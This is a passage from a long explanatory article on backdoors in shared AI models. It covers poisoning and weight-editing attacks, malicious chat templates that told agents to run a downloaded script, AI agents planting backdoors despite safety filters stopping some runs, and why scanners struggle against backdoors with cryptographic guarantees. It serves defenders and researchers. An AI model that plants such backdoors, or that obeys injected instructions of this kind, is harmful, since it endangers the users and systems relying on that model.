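# Defending against backdoors in shared and pre-trained AI models: why detection is harder than attack, and which defences remain open

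## What is a backdoored model, and how does one reach its user?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance. The trigger might be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a topic of conversation. On all other inputs the model works normally. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans", and IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, named its programme on the problem TrojAI.

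Backdoors are a worry mainly because few organisations train a model from scratch. Most download a finished model, adapt someone else's or rent access to one, so they must judge a model whose training they never saw. According to IARPA's public description of its *TrojAI* programme, the vast crowdsourced datasets behind modern AI are impractical to secure or monitor.

### A stop sign with a sticker

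The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. They took an existing design for a road-sign detector and a public dataset of 8,612 images of US signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To the training images they added copies with a sticker the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and they labelled the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. The network learned to recognise signs from the original images, and it learned from the altered copies to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. Planting a backdoor through the training examples is called data poisoning.

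Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs, without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, which here means calling a stickered stop sign a speed limit. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers:

| Detector | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
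|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues assume a fairly careful buyer, who keeps back a set of test images that the trainer never sees and rejects any model whose accuracy on them falls below a target. None of these images contains the trigger, so the measured accuracy gives no information about how the model handles images that do. Testing on ten times as many untriggered images would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change this.

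One clue in the table is that the bomb-sticker version lost 12 points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. A buyer with a clean version of the same detector could have noticed the drop, but buyers seldom have one, which is why they look for a model. They could also test the detector by putting stickers on signs, but they would have to find the sticker that triggers the backdoor.

A trigger has to be rare in normal operation, IARPA explains, or users would soon see the model misbehave. But it doesn't have to look artificial. IARPA's example is a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing, and whose backdoor makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

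### From the open web to the user's screen

Developers usually begin training a large model on text or images collected from the web, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of contributing to the training data. The TrojAI programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*) describes a more targeted route. Large datasets are often spread across many servers, and some of those servers' domain names expire. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what developers later download from it. The user normally sees none of this data, and the developer can't check all of it.

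Pre-training, the long first run in which the model learns from that material, happens on the developer's own systems or a cloud provider's. Only an intruder or an insider could interfere at this point, and an insider already has access. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code. Nobody has described that as a backdoor, but planting one would have required much the same access. Users see only the documentation of this stage that the developer chooses to publish.

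The next stage is fine-tuning, a shorter training run that adapts the model to a task. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the new training data or through the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) from which the run starts. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoning either can lead a coding agent to execute an attacker's code. Developers of agents also train on records of a stronger model's sessions on live websites, so the owner of a hostile website can plant data in the training set.

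A user who does the fine-tuning in-house can inspect the new data and watch the run, but a backdoor already in the checkpoint can survive retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs, which weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, against 72.7% for one built from a US model with no backdoor. With the sticker present, the scores were 61.6% and 70.2% respectively. When the attacker amplified the backdoor before releasing the US model, the retrained detector scored 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% with the sticker.

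Many users skip full fine-tuning and load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and training adjusts them. To build test models for TrojAI, Reese and colleagues planted backdoors in language models both with and without LoRA, a widely used adapter method. Even a careful check of the base model is therefore weak evidence that the combined model has no backdoor once someone else's adapter is added.

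Most of these files are shared through public libraries called model hubs. In 2017 the most popular hub, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries linked from it that had no checksum, a short fingerprint that lets users confirm a file is the one its maker published. Another model had a checksum that didn't match its file. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch.

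Hugging Face, today's main hub, has more than three million public model repositories. According to Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, over 9,000 models there have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these. Each one deliberately differs from its original, so finding a difference doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself earlier in 2026. Downloaders can at least see the account name and upload history, and examine the weights.

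The last stage is hosting, where someone can change a model after it has passed every check. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a Microsoft demonstration that planted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. An attacker would need write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide. Models that an organisation trained itself are therefore exposed too. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that frontier AI agents can identify such edits, but only with access to the weights, which customers who use a model through a provider's interface don't have.

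### Two attacks that resemble a backdoor

Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware. Some file formats can hold code that runs when the user loads the file and gives the attacker access to the computer, regardless of what the model outputs. A backdoor in the weights is stored only as numbers. Loading them runs no code, so the backdoor can cause harm only through the model's output, such as a misread sign or a bad command from an agent. Security software can look for executable code, but a backdoor spread through millions of weights has no comparable signature.

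To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for an input that fools an unmodified network. Gu and colleagues cite work from the same year that did this with stickers on stop signs. The attacker then has to use whatever odd pattern the search finds, whereas an attacker planting a backdoor can choose a plain yellow Post-it and train the network to respond to it.

Backdoors and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since in both cases a small patch flips the label. Reese and colleagues list this as one cause of the problems with false alarms throughout TrojAI. Their testers trained the test models to resist adversarial examples as far as reasonable, so that any patch that still worked was more likely to be a planted trigger.

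### What has turned up in the wild

TrojAI researchers ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Most of the publicly disclosed cases that Reese and colleagues review are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. One, PoisonGPT, was a tampered model offered under a name that users could mistake for the real publisher's. Researchers had also found models in a repository that contained real malicious code, but these did not rely on a hidden trigger.

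Newer cases fit the same pattern. In October 2026, Antipov reported many counterfeit models on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency for their makers (*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, 2026). One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

A case from late November comes closer to a backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious ones, from two accounts. All five abused the chat template, a small program, stored with a language model, that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads. In three of them, the words "What is" in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.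 In the other two, the template told the model to open each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack a Windows trojan hidden at the end of the file.

The three models with the trigger phrase would look backdoored to anyone using them, yet the attack needed no change to the weights, and anyone who opened the template could read it. The trigger was also crude, because "What is" must be one of the most common ways to start a question. Even so, ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the usual checks, antivirus and pickle scanners (which look for code in a common Python file format), raised no alert on the live files.

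The extent of the damage is unclear. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads, which Düzgün's headline describes as victims. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) objects that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected, and that nobody knows how many machines the malware infected. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

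There still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals or states using a backdoor in the weights themselves. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its Lazarus technique, according to Pogorelec.

How reassuring a null result is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If a search would find an existing backdoor with probability *s*, finding nothing multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − *s*. With *s* at 0.9, the odds drop to a tenth of what they were, and with *s* at 0.1, they fall by only a tenth. The TrojAI null result is probably some evidence against backdoors in small image classifiers. It is much weaker evidence for large language models, where Reese and colleagues themselves call traditional detection methods obsolete. Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it provides no evidence about the weights. A backdoor that nobody has triggered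 yet also has no victims who could report it.

The absence of known cases may well be partly due to a real lack of attacks. An attacker who can get people to paste a command into a terminal has little need to tamper with a model. Reese and colleagues expect the incentive to backdoor models to grow as AI spreads into critical systems, and they warn that the absence of cases does not guarantee safety.

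### The defender's three tasks

The first task, model scanning, is to decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor without having seen a triggered input. The buyer of the sign detector has the network and perhaps some clean photographs, but has not seen the sticker. A scanner typically returns a suspicion score, and researchers usually measure its quality by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect scanner.

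Suppose a scanner gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine backdoored-clean pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate detectors of triggered inputs.

AUROC does not account for how rare backdoors are. If ten of 10,000 models have a backdoor, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will find nine of the ten and raise about 500 false alarms.

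The second task is to catch the trigger in use. The detector is now on the road, and the defender has to decide whether something in a camera frame is controlling the model's output. This defender has an advantage over the scanner, because the sticker is in the picture. But the sticker appears only once the attack is under way, and the defender has to decide before the car acts on the label.

The third is mitigation, which means removing or weakening the backdoor while keeping the model useful. TrojAI added it in a second phase that began in 2022, partly because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Defenders can apply it to any model without first determining whether it has a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, mitigation always reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat and may leave part of the backdoor in place, and if the model had no backdoor, the owner loses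 that accuracy without any benefit.

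## Why is finding a backdoor considered harder than planting one?

The attacker chooses the trigger, while the defender has to look for it without knowing whether there is one. Researchers also say that planting a backdoor now takes few resources, that attackers can study the defences, and that backdoored models are probably rare. These reasons are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

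### Too many triggers to try

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra token in the trigger multiplies the number of possibilities by 50,000:

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time at a million tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
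| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3 × 10²³ | 10 billion years |

A million tries a second is generous, since each try means running the model at least once.

Still, the number of possible triggers is a poor guide to how hard the search is. Attackers often want a trigger that will appear in normal work without their help, which narrows the choice. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues), the paper behind Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, gives the example of an agent that turns malicious when it sees the date 2027-01-01 in the terminal. A century has about 36,500 dates, so a defender could try them all in a moment, but would first have to think of trying dates.

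Defenders can also use gradients, which measure how strongly each number in the input pushes the output in a chosen direction. Because a neural network consists mostly of smooth arithmetic, a program can calculate them with roughly the computation needed for a few ordinary runs. In trigger inversion, the defender uses gradients to adjust an input step by step until it acts as a trigger. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, but the gradient still gives a rough estimate of the effect of swapping in any other token. For a five-token trigger, one calculation ranks 250,000 possible swaps. If each correct token brought the model measurably closer to misbehaving, a defender could find the five tokens one at a time, in at most 250,000 tries instead of 3 × 10²³.

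The number of possible changes to an input has little effect on how hard they are to search, as images show. If each colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel image can change by at most four levels, which people can hardly see, the number of possible changes has more than 143,000 digits. Gradient search still usually works better on images than on text, because pixel values can change gradually.

Whether a partly correct trigger produces any response depends on the backdoor. AI News reports, in an article on a Microsoft scanner for language models, that "fuzzy" triggers, inexact versions of the real one, sometimes activate the backdoor. If three particular tokens of the five were enough, the search would shrink from ten billion years to four, even without gradients. Other backdoors are more precise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues,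 2025) reports that backdoored models mostly behaved normally when given look-alike triggers. A near miss may still shift the model's internal numbers without changing its answer, and a gradient can detect that shift. A gradient can't guide the search if nothing inside the model responds until the whole trigger is present.

A gradient search also needs a target output. For the road-sign detector, the defender can try each type of sign in turn. A language model's backdoor might produce a malicious command, an insult or slightly faulty code, so the defender has to guess which output to optimise for and may guess wrong.

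With images, the search often finds a trigger that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) examined why Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, misses backdoors, and found that it often settles on an adversarial example. In one case it produced a pattern resembling an aeroplane, which made the classifier output "airplane". To address this, they made a repaired copy of the suspect model and looked for a pattern that works on the original but not on the copy. The two models share most of their natural weaknesses, so such a pattern is more likely to come from a backdoor.

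This improved detection at every level of poisoning tested. On larger models, it often revealed a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. The ten-billion-year figure therefore applies only to guessing the trigger blindly, and a defender who only wants to know whether to trust the model may not need to find the trigger.

### Planting has become cheap

Earlier research on poisoning pre-training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but in their experiments 250 were enough to plant a backdoor.

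Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack success rate.

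Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data persisted through all the later training of a command-line agent. At 4 billion parameters, the agent ran the malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary path in the user's request, but only 10% when it was a rare string injected into an unrelated task. Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens lowered the 10% rate to 1.4%, though this was tested in only one training run.

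250 documents are probably too few to control a coding agent reliably, at least with the methods tried so far. But a popular agent handles so many requests that even a 1.4% success rate could do a lot of damage.

An attacker who can change the finished weights doesn't have to poison the training data. In one Lazarus experiment, Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in an agent model with 8 billion parameters, using 23 example sessions. The model then output the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions with the trigger, and in none of the trigger-free sessions they checked. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports rates from 51% to 99.5% for two larger models, depending on the set-up. These rates measure how often the model outputs the command, which is only the first step of a successful attack. One of the larger models'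 scores on a benchmark of agent tasks also fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. A buyer who knew the original score might notice, but a legitimate fine-tune could easily cause a drop of that size.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors in five models that take images as input. Three were content moderators, and two answered questions about text in images. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of eight runs. The completed runs cost about $9 to $30 each, and the agents changed at most 0.023% of a model's weights. With a change to the image too faint for people to see, the moderators passed 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged, and the text readers gave the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. Scores on clean images changed by at most two percentage points.

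Thirty dollars pays for the edit, but the attacker still has to get the edited model onto someone's system.

Defenders can use the same agents. Dabholkar and colleagues gave one read-only access to the weights, without the original model, any sample images or permission to run the model. The agent flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. Zeng and colleagues report that a detector built by an agent, also working without the original, caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. This kind of weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model on inputs, and it avoids the search for triggers.

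Detecting these particular edits, then, doesn't look much harder than planting them, but a defender may have to pay to check many models while an attacker pays to compromise one. If an audit also cost $30, a company could check the one model it was about to deploy for that price, but checking all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face would cost nearly $100 million. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) argues that model reuse gives the attacker a cost advantage, because compromising one widely used model can affect many users. Reuse helps the defender in the same way, because one careful audit of a popular model protects all its users, provided they download the same file that the auditor examined.

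### Who moves last?

Because researchers publish their detectors, an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it, can privately test the model against them and release it only once it passes.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) argues that no defence will be complete against an attacker who edits a model's weights directly, because the attacker can adapt the edits to any known defence. The paper's own edits reached attack success rates of at least 96% on four image datasets and evaded many of the defences of the time, which were designed with data poisoning in mind. Some other backdoors have been mathematically proven undetectable. The paper compares defending against handcrafted backdoors to automatically finding and removing malicious code in compiled software. The comparison is a good one, but people still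 have reason to run antivirus software even though it is incomplete too.

*AGENTQ* (2026) describes backdoors that depend on quantization, a routine step in which users store the weights less precisely to save memory. The backdoored models matched the clean ones to three or four significant figures on every weight statistic in the audit. Only a comparison with a trusted original revealed the change, and even then the change looked like an ordinary fine-tune. It is an open question whether the AI auditors that caught the Lazarus and TrojanMaxxing edits would do any better.

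A language model used to audit another model may itself be open to manipulation. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviews a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights. The supplier controls those weights, and therefore some of what the reviewer reads. The experiments did not include an attacker who adapts to the method, and the paper makes no claim about how the method would perform against one.

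Souly and colleagues see the order of moves differently, pointing out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model afterwards. The same applies to a published model, because the file people downloaded doesn't change. Its backdoor has to evade today's detectors and any better ones run on it in later years.

Whether defenders benefit from moving last depends largely on when the harm happens. A company that uses the same model for years and rescans it as detectors improve has a real advantage. But if the backdoor has to work only once, in the first week, a better detector next year can help explain the harm but not prevent it. Defenders could keep some detectors secret so that attackers can't test backdoors against them, but then outside researchers couldn't check how well those detectors work.

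### Rare backdoors and false alarms

In the earlier example of a scanner, ten models in 10,000 had a backdoor. Suppose that only one does (nobody knows the real figure), and that the scanner still catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones. On a million models it would give these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
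| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the scanner's flags are correct, but a flag still raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. The Lazarus detector's figures would give 91 correct flags and about 97,000 false ones.

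Showing that a scanner has a low false-alarm rate requires testing it on many clean models. The Microsoft scanner in the AI News article raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise none about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 0.009% takes more than 33,000. The language-model reviewer in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* was tested on an unusually large set of 960 clean updates of three kinds, which was enough to put the false-alarm rate below 5% for each kind. TrojanMaxxing's perfect result comes from seven backdoored models made from five originals, so it is weak evidence about false alarms.

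Some scanners also give inconclusive results. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labelled four out of five backdoored models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Acting only on the "backdoored" label would have led to no false accusations, but a user looking for a model to trust would have learned very little. Other false alarms come from natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model acquires from ordinary training with no attacker involved.

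This is a much bigger problem for a model hub than for a buyer. The hub would have to investigate some 10,000 flagged models, nearly all of which have no backdoor. A buyer choosing between two similar models can reject the flagged one and lose little, even though the flag is probably wrong. Buyers also have other information. If a new account offers a model under a name suspiciously close to a known publisher's, the chance of a backdoor before scanning might be 1 in 100, and the same flag would then be correct nearly half the time.

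A second scan of the flagged models would also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first scan's, 81 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones would remain flagged. But two scanners that look for similar traces tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Stealth against robustness

A backdoor has to escape detection, and it also has to survive whatever the owner does to the model afterwards. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that researchers had studied these two requirements separately and so underestimated the defender. They varied the number of poisoned images in two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (1.23 million images in 1,000 classes). Then they measured how well the attack worked and how well their detector separated poisoned models from clean ones:

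| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Lukas and Kerschbaum found that adding more poisoned data made a backdoor more effective and harder to remove, but also easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model lowered its clean accuracy by about one percentage point when its training data contained ten poisoned images, and by nearly two points when it contained 2,000. They found no data-poisoning attack that was both robust and undetectable.

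The detector would not have been enough on its own, because its AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.76 across six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, which is far from reliable. The defender did well there mainly because repair had little downside. The experiments are from 2023 and cover only image models.

The more serious limit is that the trade-off is much weaker for attackers who control the weights. Lukas and Kerschbaum built an attack of this kind that still succeeded at least 75% of the time after their repair, and their detector's AUROC was no higher than 0.66. Anyone who uploads a backdoored model to a hub controls its weights, so the trade-off is more reassuring to a developer worried about web data than to someone downloading a stranger's model.

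Backdoors planted by editing a model directly can also be fragile. Dabholkar and colleagues used quantization to compress several of their backdoored models. One moderator's backdoor survived intact at both levels of compression they tried. At the milder level, the other backdoors stopped working almost entirely, but the models also got worse on ordinary images, and some produced hardly any usable output. They conclude that quantization is not a reliable defence, which is right if the aim is to rescue the model. But a buyer who is free to choose another model can treat the damage as a warning sign, because the unedited models kept working after the same compression.

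### Acting without proof

The attacker's advantage is greatest over someone who has to certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. Most users don't need to know whether a model has one, because they can discard it on suspicion, retrain it or limit what it can do.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, said in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft recommends measures that work without such proof, such as giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting outbound network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. Zeng and colleagues say the damage Lazarus could do depends on the agent's permissions, however small the edit. For example, a command to download an attacker's script does nothing if the agent can't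 reach the attacker's server.

Each option has a drawback. Discarding a model helps only if the replacement is less risky. Retraining from scratch costs the money the user hoped to save by downloading a model, and a shorter retraining run may leave the backdoor in place. Restrictions make an agent less useful, and they work only if the harm requires a further action that the user can block. They would do little for a content moderator that passes a forbidden image, or for a car that relies on its sign detector, because in those cases the wrong answer is itself the harm.

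## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

Future scanners may still find a backdoor that today's scanners miss. Cryptography can provide stronger protection, because breaking a code can take more computation than anyone has, even when everyone knows how the code works. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can protect a backdoor in the same way. Their proofs apply to all present and future detectors, but each proof covers only certain models and a certain kind of access to them.

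In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model approves the loan. Unlike the stop-sign backdoor, which was triggered by a yellow sticker, this one has no single trigger. A program uses the company's secret backdoor key to work out a small change for each application.

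### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a detector receives a model that came either from an honest training program or from a malicious one, and has to tell which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing. In symbols, for every efficient detector *A*,

|Pr[*A* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*A* flags an honest model]| ≤ a negligible amount.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*. An efficient detector that flags 30% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 30% of backdoored ones, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. A detector with unlimited time could succeed, for example by trying every key.

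Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of defender. A black-box defender, such as a customer of a hosted model, can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A white-box defender, such as someone who downloads a model from a hub, also sees the architecture and every weight, which makes a backdoor much harder to hide.

### A lock made from a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor triggered by a simple check. The attacker divides the numbers that make up an input into *n* groups and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. An input passes the check if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. A given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 10³⁰ for 100 groups. But someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one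 number in each group. The backdoored network runs this check alongside the original network and gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input passes.

Random testing will almost never open the lock, but the secret bits are in the network, so anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Someone who sees enough triggered inputs can also work them out.

A digital signature solves both problems. Software companies sign updates with a secret key, and customers' computers use a public key to check that the updates are genuine. Neither knowing the public key nor seeing many signed messages helps anyone forge a signature. In the backdoored model, one part of the input serves as the message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

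The model contains only the public key, so a defender would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The signature scheme is designed to make that infeasible. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction works for any classifier whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature.

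Reading the weights doesn't help the defender find a triggered input either, but it may reveal the signature checker, which a model for approving loans doesn't need. A buyer who spots the checker can reject the model without learning how to trigger the backdoor. The weight audits by AI agents described earlier look for this sort of unneeded mechanism, and the signature proof doesn't rule out their success.

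The signature is also fragile, because a slight change to the signed part of the input invalidates it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. It works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change and the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature stays valid despite the noise.

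Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. The backdoor would then survive, though the model's owner would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning changed nothing.

### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

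The stronger result in the 2022 paper covers a much narrower class of models, those trained with the random Fourier features method. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and are never trained. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs, and training adjusts only the final layer, which combines these cosines into a decision.

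The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, which still look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but contain a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the model's decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The defender may see all the weights and training data, and may even check that the company ran the agreed training program correctly, but this doesn't help unless the defender also verifies that the random numbers were drawn without tampering.

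This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. Its trigger is the same change to every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after "cleaning" can subtract the first version from the second and reuse the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative values. Detecting this backdoor would require finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data. Modern networks also start from random weights, but training changes them in every layer. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive training.

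*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks by assuming that honest suppliers scramble their models too. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, ensures that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient program can tell their scrambled versions apart.

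On its own this isn't enough, because a backdoored circuit and a clean one don't give the same output on every input. Kalavasis and colleagues close the gap with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed of *λ* bits into 2*λ* bits that look random. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks a secret seed, runs the generator and stores the result in the circuit. The backdoor opens for an input that contains a seed producing the stored number.
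2. Now swap the stored number for a truly random one. No efficient program can notice the difference.
3. The generator can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible numbers, so the chance that any seed produces the random one is at most 2^(−λ). The backdoor can almost certainly never open, and the circuit gives the same outputs as a clean one.
4. After scrambling, no efficient program can tell this circuit from the clean one. It can't tell the working backdoor from the clean circuit either, because steps 2 and 3 link the two.

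A signature check again stops people from reusing triggers they have seen. For language models, whose inputs have no least significant digits, the attacker hides the trigger in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. This also assumes that a suitable method of hiding messages in text exists.

| Backdoor | What the defender can see | Models covered | Unproven assumption | Does an ordinary deep network qualify? |
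|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier with long enough inputs | One-way functions exist | Yes |
| Random Fourier features | Everything, including training data | One hidden layer of untrained cosine units | Lattice problems are hard | No |
| Random ReLU network | Everything, including training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding sparse patterns in noise is hard | No |
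| Obfuscated network | All weights | Any network scrambled after training | One-way functions and obfuscation exist | Only if its maker scrambles it |

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Models on public hubs are generally ordinary, unscrambled weights, and a buyer could refuse a scrambled model. But a supplier might scramble a model for a legitimate reason, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data, so refusing could exclude some honest suppliers.

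The impossibility results therefore matter most to customers of hosted models, who can't see the weights. For someone who downloads an ordinary deep network, these proofs don't establish whether detection is possible.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raises a problem that even a defender with unlimited computing power would face. The defender in the paper has the whole training set and wants to find the poisoned examples. Many defences look for outliers, on the assumption that poisoned examples differ from natural ones.

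To show where this fails, Khaddaj and colleagues added computer-generated hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the labels, which were still correct. The trained model became more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when a hat was added. Much the same dataset could have arisen without an attacker, if some of the cats had been photographed wearing hats.

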